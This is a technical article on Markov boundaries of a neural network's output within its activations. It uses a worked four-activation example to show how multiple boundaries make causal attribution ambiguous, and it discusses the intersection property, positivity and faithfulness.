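# Markov boundaries of a neural network's output in its activations, and causal attribution when there is more than one

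## What a Markov boundary is, and what it is meant to show inside a network

A Markov boundary of a variable is a set of other variables that contains all the information the rest have about it, and that would lose some of this information if any member were removed. The idea comes from statistics, where analysts use it to decide which measurements a prediction needs. In a neural network, the variable is the output, and the measurements are the activations, the values the network computes on the way to the output. Once the activations in a Markov boundary are known, the other activations add no information about the output.

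Such a set is appealing because it might help explain why a model produced an output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether a language model's refusal of a user's request came from an internal concept of toxicity or only from a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A refusal based on the concept itself is much more likely to carry over safely to new requests. A minimal set of internal values that suffices to predict the refusal may not answer this question, because a value can help predict an output without helping to produce it, and requiring the set to be minimal doesn't rule such values out.

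### Activations, components and circuits

An activation is the value that one internal unit of a network takes on a given input. A component is any internal part that someone might credit with a behaviour, such as a single neuron, a whole layer or an attention head. Attention heads move information between positions in the text in a transformer, the design behind current language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a few active units from a much larger dictionary. They hope that each unit, called a feature, tracks one concept, but Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the dictionary isn't guaranteed to contain the concept an investigator is looking for.

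To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they replace an activation with zero, its mean over many inputs, or a value from another input, and check whether the output changes. Patching is ablation with a value from a chosen other input. Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the activation of one module in the first block with that module's activation on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the corresponding module in either the second or the third block also changed the answer.

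A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers propose carries out some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual tests. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour (necessity), and the circuit alone should reproduce it (sufficiency). Interpretability papers seldom mention Markov boundaries, and the circuit is their closest equivalent, though the two are defined differently.

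### The definitions

A trained network usually computes the same output every time for the same input, so the randomness in its activations comes from the inputs. Drawing inputs from a distribution makes every activation and the output random variables. General results about random variables then apply to them without any special proof for networks.

The basic relation is conditional independence. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define it as follows: X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

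P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x and y, and for every value z that has positive probability. In words, anyone who already knows Z gains nothing about Y by learning X. The restriction to values of positive probability looks like a technicality, but it means that combinations of activations which never occur have no bearing on the matter, even if the network would respond to them in a perfectly definite way.

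Conditional mutual information turns the yes-or-no relation into a quantity:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [ P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) · P(y | z)) ]

The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the value of Y in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after one learns Z. An equivalent form that is easier to compute with is I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

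Let Y be the network's output and T the candidate set, meaning the activations the investigator is searching. A subset M of T is a Markov blanket of Y if Y is conditionally independent of the rest of T given M. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, note that this amounts to I(Y; M) = I(Y; T), so the blanket has all the information about Y that T has. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no proper subset that is also a Markov blanket.

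The terms "Markov blanket" and "Markov boundary" both go back to Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, but they have been used loosely since. For example, *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) credits Pearl with the term "Markov blanket" but uses it only for the minimal set, which is Pearl's boundary. The distinction is worth keeping because a blanket is easy to find. The whole candidate set is always one, since it leaves nothing to screen off, and any set that contains a blanket is also a blanket.

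A boundary also always exists, at least for a finite candidate set, because one can start with the full set and remove superfluous members until none remain. The boundary can be empty, if no candidate is related to the output. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) makes the same two observations. It is one of the few works that apply the idea to learned representations, although it uses a geometric relation between vectors rather than a probabilistic one between activations.

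The discarding procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest blanket, because "minimal" means only that nothing more can be deleted. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) gives an example with p variables that are shares of a fixed total, so that any p − 1 of them determine the last. The first variable alone is a Markov boundary of the outcome, and so is the set of the other p − 1, because together they determine the first and no smaller selection of them does. Attention weights have this structure, since the weights a head assigns to earlier positions add up to one. If an output depended only on the weight at the first position, the remaining weights would also suffice to predict it.

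The same example shows that a boundary need not be unique. There are known conditions that guarantee uniqueness, but *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) reports that data violating them are common in practice. The simplest violation is an exact copy. If Z always equals X, replacing X with Z in any boundary that contains X gives another boundary. Uniqueness can also fail without exact copies. Wang and Wang construct a case in which X and Z each take three values and sometimes differ, yet {X, W} and {Z, W} are both boundaries of Y.

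Evidence about circuits bears only indirectly on Markov boundaries, because the two have to pass different tests. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the investigator disables everything else in the network. A set of activations is a Markov blanket if its recorded values predict the output as well as all the candidate activations do, which can be established without intervening on the network. Li and Subramani measure a circuit's necessity by setting the whole circuit to zero at once and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up. A circuit with several unnecessary members can do well on that measure, whereas a single unnecessary member disqualifies a set from being a Markov boundary.

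### Why the output's place in the network helps

In most sciences, a variable's Markov boundary includes variables that are not its causes. Pearl and colleagues show that in a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows encode which variables depend directly on which, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents together form a Markov blanket. Children belong there because effects are informative about their causes. Their other parents belong because two causes of the same effect carry information about each other once the effect is known. For example, burnt toast on its own is no evidence about whether the house is on fire, but if the smoke alarm is sounding, burnt toast explains the alarm and makes a fire less likely.

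A blanket read off the graph in this way need not be minimal. *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (Mokhtarian, Akbari and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every independence the graph implies holds in the data (the Markov property) and that the data contain no others (faithfulness). Under these assumptions, the blanket is minimal and is the only boundary. Even then, the boundary of a disease would mix its causes with its symptoms and other causes of those symptoms.

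A network's output is an easier case because, within one forward pass, computation runs only from input to output. The output therefore has no effects among the activations, and there are no other causes of its effects to consider. When a language model writes a long answer, each word it produces feeds into the activations that produce the next, but an investigator can handle this by using only activations that precede the output in question. The remaining candidates all come before the output, and any that carries information about it is either a cause of it or a proxy.

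A proxy is an activation that carries the same information as a cause but does not affect the output. Proxies arise because activations share inputs. If two units both respond to a negation in the sentence, and later layers use only one of them, the other still predicts how the network handles negations. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing, which trains a classifier to predict a concept from the activations, can return many false positives for the same reason, since units often correlate with a concept without causally mediating it. Minimality might be expected to exclude proxies, since a proxy is redundant once the cause is included. A very small network is enough to test whether it does.

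### A network with four activations

Let the input consist of three independent fair bits, u, v and w. The network has four activations, A = u, B = u, C = v and D = w, and its output is

Y = ReLU(A + C − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit takes A and C as its inputs. It has no connection to B or D. Since w affects only D, four cases cover everything that can happen:

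| u | v | A | B | C | A + C − 1 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

So Y is 1 when A and C are both 1, and 0 otherwise. With probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, its entropy is

H(Y) = −(1/4) log₂(1/4) − (3/4) log₂(3/4) = 0.811 bits.

If A is 0, Y is certainly 0, and if A is 1, Y equals C, a fair coin with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty about Y on average, so I(Y; A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. A gives more information about Y when C is already known. Knowing C also leaves half a bit on average, and learning A then removes all of it, so I(Y; A | C) = 0.5 bits. The information increases because A affects Y only when C is 1, and an observer who knows C can tell when that is the case.

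For an observer who knows both B and C, though, I(Y; A | B, C) = 0. B always equals A, so B and C already determine Y, and A adds no information even though it is one of the two activations from which the network computes its output.

Because the four activations together fix Y, checking for blankets is simple. A set is a blanket exactly when it leaves no uncertainty about Y on the inputs that occur. D never reduces the uncertainty, so only subsets of A, B and C matter:

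| Known activations | Uncertainty left about Y (bits) | Markov blanket? | Markov boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.811 | no | no |
| A, or B, or C | 0.5 | no | no |
| A and B | 0.5 | no | no |
| A and C | 0 | yes | yes |
| B and C | 0 | yes | yes |
| A, B and C | 0 | yes | no |

Both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries of Y. Each set determines the output, but would no longer do so if either member were removed. Minimality excludes D and the set that contains both A and B. It cannot exclude B itself, because A and B are each redundant only when the other is present.

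Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows the same effect in an even smaller case, as part of a study of which inputs one can remove from a fixed decision system. If only the states 00 and 11 can occur, and they require different decisions, either input alone is a minimal sufficient set. The four-activation network reduces to this case when C is 1, since Y then equals A, and A and B are either both 0 or both 1. Simas also proves that a single smallest sufficient set exists whenever every combination of input values can occur. B can substitute for A in the network because A = 1 never occurs with B = 0.

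The closest published counterpart is a genetics example in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010). It has three genes, A, B and C, and a trait T. Both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries of T, although A is a cause of T and B is merely confounded with it. An algorithm that returns only {B, C} misses A, which affects T, and directs attention to B, which does not. More data would not help, because both sets remain boundaries in an infinite sample. Screening for duplicates would not help either, because A and B do not determine each other in the example.

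Having more than one Markov boundary is harmless for prediction. Statnikov and Aliferis prove that the Markov boundaries are exactly the sets that predict as well as possible and contain nothing redundant, so a person who only wants to forecast Y can use B and C. The problem arises when the members of a boundary are taken to be causes. Pearl and colleagues describe a way to build a graph by putting variables in chronological order, choosing for each a minimal set of predecessors that screens off the others, and drawing an arrow to it from every member of that set. By analogy with causal explanation, they treat the chosen predecessors as direct causes. They add that the choice is unique if every combination of values has positive probability. In the four-activation network that condition fails, and the procedure may just as well draw an arrow from B to Y and none from A. The resulting graph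 would describe the joint distribution of the activations and the output perfectly but get the wiring wrong.

An engineer with access to the network could find the mistake by ablating B and seeing that Y does not change. The engineer cannot find it from recorded activations alone, however many inputs they cover, because A and B agree on all of them. A method that uses only these recordings and reports a single boundary must choose between A and B for a reason unrelated to how the network computes Y, such as their order in a file.

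## Choosing the output, the candidate activations and the inputs

The four-activation example had one output, a short list of candidate activations and a known distribution of inputs. In a real network, an investigator has to choose all three, and a poor choice can make the boundary trivial or make it the answer to a different question. The consequences of a choice are easy to work out, because the test for blankets from the example works for any deterministic output.

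Suppose the candidate set T fixes the output Y, so that H(Y | T) = 0. For any subset M, write T \ M for the candidates outside it. The information they add about Y is

I(Y; T \ M | M) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | T) = H(Y | M).

M is therefore a Markov blanket exactly when H(Y | M) = 0, which means that M determines the output on the support (the combinations of activation values that occur with positive probability).

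### The output

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random. An investigator can treat a single logit, all the logits, the most probable token, or the token drawn as the output.

A coarser output can have a smaller Markov boundary. Suppose a logit equals 2A + C, where A and C are independent fair bits and the only candidate activations, and the network answers "yes" when the logit exceeds 1. The logit takes a different value for each combination of A and C, so its boundary is {A, C}. The answer is "yes" exactly when A is 1, so the boundary of the answer is {A}.

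A randomly drawn token is the most demanding of these choices. All the activations together determine only the probability of each token, not which one is drawn. For M to screen off the other activations, M alone must give the same probabilities as all the activations do. A boundary of the drawn token is therefore a boundary of the whole list of probabilities.

How much the choice matters in practice depends on what the extra logits contain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that process both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the image had. From a larger set of logits, they could also predict a sphere's material and size when the question had mentioned only its colour. A set of activations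 that determines the logits contains all the information that the logits do. A blanket for the larger set must therefore contain at least as much information about the sphere's material and size as those logits do.

A dataset label, such as whether a review is positive or an answer is correct, isn't an output of the network. Ablating an activation can change the output but not the label, so no activation causes the label. If someone labelled the inputs of the four-activation network by the bit w, the boundary of the label would be {D}, the only activation unrelated to Y. Similarly, activations found by searching a language model with sentiment labels may not be causes of the model's output.

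Labels and outputs can differ a lot in language models. *Structured but Silent* (2026) summarises several studies in which a model's hidden states, the activation vectors at each position in the text, carried a correct answer or a sign of error that did not appear in the model's output. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a probe for such knowledge on correct answers paired with incorrect ones from the same model. The probe's target is whether an answer is correct, which is a different variable from the answer the model would give.

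A probe's success in predicting correctness may not be evidence of a gap of this kind. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when the model writes its own answers, ten simple features of the visible answer text predict correctness at least as well as probes of the hidden states. The paper does find a gap in a controlled task, where the model judges a proposed final position for an ant that has moved around a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own verdict scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5.

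### The layers

In a plain layered network, each layer's activations are computed only from the layer before it. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, write this as a Markov chain from the input through each layer to the output. Given the last hidden layer, the output is therefore independent of everything earlier. If the candidate set includes that layer, it always contains a boundary, and the search may report only that the output depends on the units directly connected to it. Adding the output unit's own input to the candidates makes the result even less informative. In the four-activation network, that input, A + C − 1, would be a boundary by itself.

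The usual way around this is to search one layer at a time. Vu and colleagues look within each layer for the smallest set of neurons that screens off the rest of that layer from a class's logit. They assume that this set is unique, but it is not always, as the four-activation network shows. A boundary in an early layer is a more substantial finding than one in the last layer, because several steps of computation separate it from the output. Each boundary still concerns only its own layer, so boundaries in different layers are not competing answers to the same question.

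Transformers need more care because information can bypass a component. At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each attention head and each MLP (a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time) adds its output to this vector. The residual stream after a given layer is the only route from earlier layers to later ones. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the state at a position in such a model depends only on the tokens up to that position. Screening off earlier layers from the next token therefore requires the residual stream at all positions up to and including the position where the model predicts that token. After the last layer, the residual stream at that final position is enough.

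The output of a single head or MLP has no such guarantee, even in the last layer, because the model adds it to a vector that already contains the contributions of every earlier component. To use heads and MLPs as candidates, one can take all their outputs at the final position and the initial vector for the token there. These add up to the final residual stream, so they determine the output.

### The units

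The candidate variables don't have to be neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat learned directions and sparse autoencoder features as alternative sets of variables, which an investigator obtains by transforming the activations. The choice affects both the size of the boundary and its members. If A and C are the only candidates, the boundary of Y = ReLU(A + C − 1) is {A, C}. If the investigator instead describes the same layer by A + C and A − C, the boundary is {A + C}.

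If any function of the activations can count as a unit, the problem is trivial, because the output is itself such a function and forms a boundary with a single member. Restricting the units to linear directions prevents this in early layers but not at the end of a transformer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates after a final normalisation. The weights therefore define a direction that gives the logit exactly.

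*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The investigator recodes the activations with an invertible function, patches some of the recoded units, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the recoding can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.

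Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. With a sufficiently flexible recoding, an algorithm for this task matched the patched network's answers 100% of the time, even when the network had random weights and couldn't do the task. The recoding failed on test sentences with names absent from training, which suggests it had partly memorised the examples.

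The theorem is about interventions, so it doesn't apply directly to Markov boundaries, but the same problem arises because a flexible enough recoding can itself perform the computation that the investigator then attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. For a Markov boundary, a reasonable precaution is to choose the units without using the output. Neurons meet this condition, and so do the features of a sparse autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations. Because that reconstruction is approximate, the features may not determine the output, so an investigator may need to include the reconstruction error as another candidate.

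### The inputs

A boundary depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the network. If u is always 1 in the four-activation network, then Y equals C and the boundary is {C}. If v is always 1 and u varies, then Y equals A, and {A} and {B} are both boundaries. When the two groups of inputs are combined, the boundaries are again {A, C} and {B, C}. The network computes the same formula throughout, so a difference between the boundaries of two groups is not by itself evidence of two mechanisms.

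The opposite mistake is to take a boundary from a mixed dataset as evidence of one mechanism. A set that determines the output on all the inputs also determines it within each group. A boundary for the pooled inputs therefore contains a boundary for every group, but doesn't show which members matter for which group. It may even contain activations that don't matter within any single group. If the output equals A on English prompts and 1 − A on French ones, {A} is a boundary for each language, but the pooled boundary also needs activations that distinguish the languages.

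Such a mixture can easily go unnoticed in a circuit search. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box. They ran a standard circuit search, which averages the importance of each connection over the dataset and keeps the top 5%. They then measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the correct answer that the circuit recovers, where 0 means no better than an empty circuit.

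| Inputs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

By this measure the mixed circuit is at least as good as each specialised one, so a high score doesn't show that it combines two mechanisms. Its connections show this, since it shares 15% of them only with the arithmetic circuit, 55% only with the box circuit and 28% with both.

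A single task can also mix inputs that rely on different circuits. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. To separate such mixtures, they group the inputs by which connections matter for each input before searching for circuits. This separated different tasks cleanly and mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than grouping the inputs at random.

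An investigator could do the same for Markov boundaries by searching each group separately. Each group has a smaller support, however, which makes it easier for a set of activations to determine the output by accident. If the investigator groups inputs by predicted class, that class is constant within each group, so its boundary is empty. Vu and colleagues use inputs from one class at a time but avoid this problem by taking the class's logit as the output. For goldfish pictures, the resulting boundary concerns what makes the network score some higher than others, and need not include whatever separates goldfish from other fish.

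### How exact the match must be

The definition of a Markov boundary, taken literally, fails on almost any recorded dataset. Suppose a neuron takes a different value on each of 10,000 prompts. Its value identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the output, so the neuron is a Markov blanket by itself. It is also a Markov boundary unless the output is constant. If 4,000 neurons have this property, there are 4,000 single-neuron boundaries, and some of those neurons may have no influence on the output.

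*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. If each sentence is assigned its own integer, the integer contains as much information about any property of the sentence as a language model's representation does, though the integers are useless in practice. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) observes that most deterministic networks give each item in a dataset its own vector of activations, so every layer contains all the information the input has about the label.

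Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions on a transformer language model's design and training, different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state in any layer of the models they tested. Storing the weights with only 4 or 8 bits of precision produced no matches either.

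These results concern whole vectors. A single neuron can distinguish fewer inputs, because many neurons output zero on a large share of inputs and a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. But a handful of neurons together may still identify every prompt. A table that lists the output for each recorded combination of their values would then predict the output on those prompts, but it would have no entry for new combinations that arise on other inputs. To say how well a set of activations predicts the output, the investigator therefore has to specify how a predictor may generalise or how finely it may distinguish values.

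One approach is to add noise, which makes nearly equal activations hard to tell apart. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) trained handwritten-digit classifiers with random noise added to every hidden neuron. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the number of errors from 50 to 51, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to 2,200.

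The boundary depends on where the noise enters. In the four-activation network, if noise entered inside the network, A and B would each have separate noise, and only A's would reach the output. B could then no longer replace A, and {A, C} would be the only boundary. If noise is added only to the recordings, A and B become two imperfect measurements of u. Each carries information about u that the other lacks, so the boundary grows to {A, B, C}.

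Another approach is to round the activations into bins, but the bin width can change the result. Geiger points out that with very narrow bins almost every input gets its own bin, which brings back the original problem, while with very wide bins all inputs share one bin and the information is lost. Rounding may also discard differences that the output depends on. The candidates then no longer determine the output, so the investigator has to compare H(Y | M) with H(Y | T) instead of with zero.

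A third option is to limit the predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a class V of permitted predictors and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)],

where f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the value y after seeing x. If V contains every function, this is the ordinary conditional entropy. If V contains only simple functions, an encrypted message has almost no usable information about its contents, although in principle it determines them. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate the quantity reliably from a limited sample when the class is simple enough.

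Hewitt and colleagues extend the idea to information beyond what one already has:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

To estimate how much R improves prediction of the output beyond B, one can train one probe on B and another on B and R together, then compare their losses. If B is M and R is the other candidates, a value of zero means that M is a blanket relative to the predictors in V. A neuron that has a distinct value on each input no longer counts as a blanket for that reason alone, because a predictor in V must also be able to compute the output from those values.

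However, the boundary now depends on V, the class of predictors. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits A and C is 1. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, can do no better than chance here, so the boundary for that class is empty even though the output depends on both bits. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of class open. This dependence on V resembles the difficulty Sutter and colleagues describe for recodings.

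Even with a suitable class of predictors, the measured information loss is rarely exactly zero, so an investigator also needs an error threshold. In the four-activation network, any threshold below 0.5 bits leaves the boundaries unchanged. At 0.5 bits, A, B or C alone is enough, and at 0.811 bits, the empty set is enough. The threshold should apply to the total loss compared with the full candidate set, not to each deletion. If 100 activations each contribute 0.01 bits, a search that accepts any single loss below 0.02 bits can delete them all one by one and lose a full bit.

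## When the Markov boundary is unique, and why activations often break the conditions

In the four-activation network, recorded activations cannot settle whether A or B belongs in the boundary. The problem would not arise if the output had only one boundary, and the usual guarantee of that is a rule called the intersection property. Write Y ⊥ K | S for "Y is conditionally independent of K given S". For any non-overlapping sets K, L and S of candidate activations, the rule is

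if Y ⊥ K | (L, S) and Y ⊥ L | (K, S), then Y ⊥ (K, L) | S.

In words, if an observer who knows S would learn nothing more about the output from K after seeing L, and nothing more from L after seeing K, then K and L together must also add nothing. The four-activation network breaks this rule. Given C, A adds nothing once B is known and B adds nothing once A is known, but the two together provide half a bit of information about the output.

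### The proof

The proof also uses three rules that hold for every distribution. All three follow from the way conditional mutual information adds up:

I(Y; K, L | S) = I(Y; K | S) + I(Y; L | K, S).

No term can be negative, so the left side is zero exactly when both terms on the right are zero. Boege (2025) states the rules in this compact form in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence*. If K and L together add nothing to S, then K alone adds nothing to S (decomposition), and L adds nothing to S and K (weak union). Conversely, if K adds nothing to S, and L adds nothing to S and K, then K and L together add nothing to S (contraction).

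Suppose Y has two different boundaries, M₁ and M₂. Let S contain the members they share, K the other members of M₁, L the other members of M₂, and R the candidates in neither boundary. Neither K nor L can be empty, because otherwise one boundary would contain the other, and the larger one would not be minimal. In the four-activation network, M₁ = {A, C} and M₂ = {B, C}, so S = {C}, K = {A}, L = {B} and R = {D}.

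| Step | Claim | Reason | In the four-activation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L and R add nothing to K and S | M₁ is a blanket | true |
| 2 | K and R add nothing to L and S | M₂ is a blanket | true |
| 3 | L adds nothing to K and S, and K adds nothing to L and S | decomposition, from 1 and 2 | true |
| 4 | K and L together add nothing to S | intersection, from 3 | false: A and B add 0.5 bits to C |
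| 5 | R adds nothing to K, L and S | weak union, from 1 | true |
| 6 | K, L and R together add nothing to S | contraction, from 4 and 5 | false: they add 0.5 bits to C |

S is a blanket by step 6. But S is a proper subset of the boundary M₁, and no proper subset of a boundary can be a blanket, so there cannot be two boundaries. In the network, the argument fails at step 4, the only step that uses the intersection property.

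Pearl and Paz (2012), in *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference*, give this proof for d-separation, the criterion for reading independences off a causal graph. They also point out that when the boundary is unique, one can delete redundant variables in any order and always end with the same set. In the four-activation network, deleting A first leads to {B, C}, but deleting B first leads to {A, C}.

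### Why it helps if every combination occurs

The best-known condition that guarantees the intersection property is strict positivity, which means every combination of values has positive probability. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the condition as "if all events may occur, then they may occur together".

To see why this works, take values k, l and s of K, L and S that occur together. Since K adds nothing to L and S, P(y | k, l, s) = P(y | l, s). Since L adds nothing to K and S, P(y | k, l, s) = P(y | k, s). Therefore

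P(y | k, s) = P(y | l, s)

for every k and l that occur together with s. If all pairs do, one can hold k fixed and let l vary. The left side stays the same, so the right side cannot depend on l. By the same argument the left side cannot depend on k, and neither set has any information to add to S.

In the four-activation network with C = 1, the output is 1 with probability 1 if A = 1 and with probability 0 if B = 0. The argument would show that these probabilities are equal if some input produced both A = 1 and B = 0, but no input does.

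When activations determine a network's output, the joint distribution of the activations and the output can't be strictly positive, because some combinations never occur, such as Y = 1 with A = 0 in the example. The uniqueness argument still holds, since it only requires that the candidate activations occur in every combination. *Introduction to Machine Learning* also leaves the predicted variable out of the positivity condition.

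When the candidates determine the output, Simas proves without using probabilities that if two sets of candidates, M₁ and M₂, each determine it, then the members they share also determine it. Suppose two states s and s′ agree on the shared members. Let t be the state that copies s on M₁ and s′ everywhere else. Since t matches s on M₁, it has the same output as s. It also matches s′ on M₂, because s and s′ agree on the shared members, so it has the same output as s′. Hence s and s′ have the same output, as the claim requires.

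The proof requires that the state t can occur. In Simas's two-bit example, only 00 and 11 can occur. If M₁ is the first bit and M₂ the second, t is 01, which cannot occur, so the proof fails. If 01 and 10 can also occur, the response may depend on the first bit, the second or both, but in each case there is only one minimal set.

Simas also measured how much the range of inputs can matter, using a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from sixteen blocks per image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine the prediction on the 510 distinct test images, but fifteen are necessary if all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations can occur. Although this example uses a decision tree, the proof also applies to a layer of a neural network's activations, since they are the inputs to the rest of the computation.

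Missing combinations do not always produce a second boundary, as *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples* (2026) points out for labelled data. Wang and Wang prove in their Lemma 1 that if an activation X belongs to some but not all boundaries of the output, then X has a value x, and the remaining candidates have a combination of values k, such that x and k each occur but never together. For the activation A, one such pair is A = 1 and B = C = D = 0.

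The lemma can only rule out a second boundary, and even that is hard because k specifies all the other candidates at once. Even if we record only whether each unit is on or off, a layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns. A dataset will almost always lack some of them, whether or not the output has several boundaries.

### Weaker conditions

Positivity is a stronger condition than the proof needs. Boege describes a sharper test for discrete variables, which several fields discovered independently. For each value of S, the test uses a graph with a dot for every value of K and every value of L that can occur with that value of S. Two dots are joined if their values can occur together with that value of S. If the graph is connected, the chain of equal probabilities in the positivity argument still reaches every value, even if some pairs of values never occur together. If the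 graph is connected for every value of S, K and L cannot violate the intersection property.

With C fixed in the four-activation network, the dot for A = 0 connects only to B = 0, and the dot for A = 1 only to B = 1, so the graph has two pieces. If a few inputs also produce A = 1 and B = 0, a new line joins the two pieces. The distribution is still not positive, since A = 0 and B = 1 never occur together. But {A, C} is now the only boundary, because B = 0 no longer determines the value of A.

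When the graph has several pieces, K and L each determine which piece the current values belong to. If each set is redundant once the other is known, then a theorem in Boege's survey, sometimes called the double Markov property, shows that the identity of the piece contains everything K and L add about the output. So one set can replace the other only if the same quantity can be computed exactly from either set and this quantity is all that matters about them for the output. In the four-activation network, the shared quantity is the input bit u.

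A shared quantity does not create additional boundaries if the output does not depend on it. If Y were equal to C, A and B would still be copies of each other, but {C} would be the only boundary. Boege gives a similar case, in which two variables always take opposite values and the third is independent of both.

In *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, Peters (2014) proves a corresponding result for variables with a continuous joint density. The intersection property holds for every possible outcome variable exactly when the pieces of the support can be linked by lines parallel to the axes. A support that is a single connected region always meets this condition, even if it leaves much of the space empty.

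Peters also gives an example in which the property fails. The first variable is uniform over the ranges from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The second equals the first plus noise of at most 0.3, so the two always have the same sign. The outcome is about 10 if the second variable is positive and about 0 if it is negative. Each variable alone contains as much information about the outcome as the pair does, although neither determines the other. The outcome depends on the second variable, but the same distribution could arise if it depended directly on the first. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct graph from such data.

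### What faithfulness adds

Faithfulness also guarantees a unique boundary, because a faithful distribution has exactly the independences that its graph implies through d-separation, and d-separation always satisfies the intersection property. Statnikov and colleagues note that some unfaithful distributions have the intersection property too.

The difference between the two assumptions matters for attribution. When the candidate set is one layer of a plain layered network, the units that later layers use determine the output, so they form a blanket. Every blanket contains a boundary. If there is only one boundary, it must therefore lie among those units and cannot contain a proxy. This argument requires only uniqueness and a candidate set that includes all the units in use. If the investigator left A out of the four-activation example, {B, C} would be the only boundary and B would still be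 a proxy.

If faithfulness holds, every unit that feeds the output directly belongs to the Markov boundary. Without faithfulness, the boundary can omit a unit whose direct connection never affects the output on the inputs that occur.

The four-activation network violates faithfulness. A and the output are independent given B and C, but the graph does not imply this independence because it has a connection from A to the output.

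*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) assumes faithfulness and a density that is positive for every combination of the variables' possible values. It proves that, under these conditions, exactly one minimal set of features achieves the lowest possible error in tabular regression. Its simulated dataset, SCM3K, meets the density condition because every variable has independent noise with unrestricted range.

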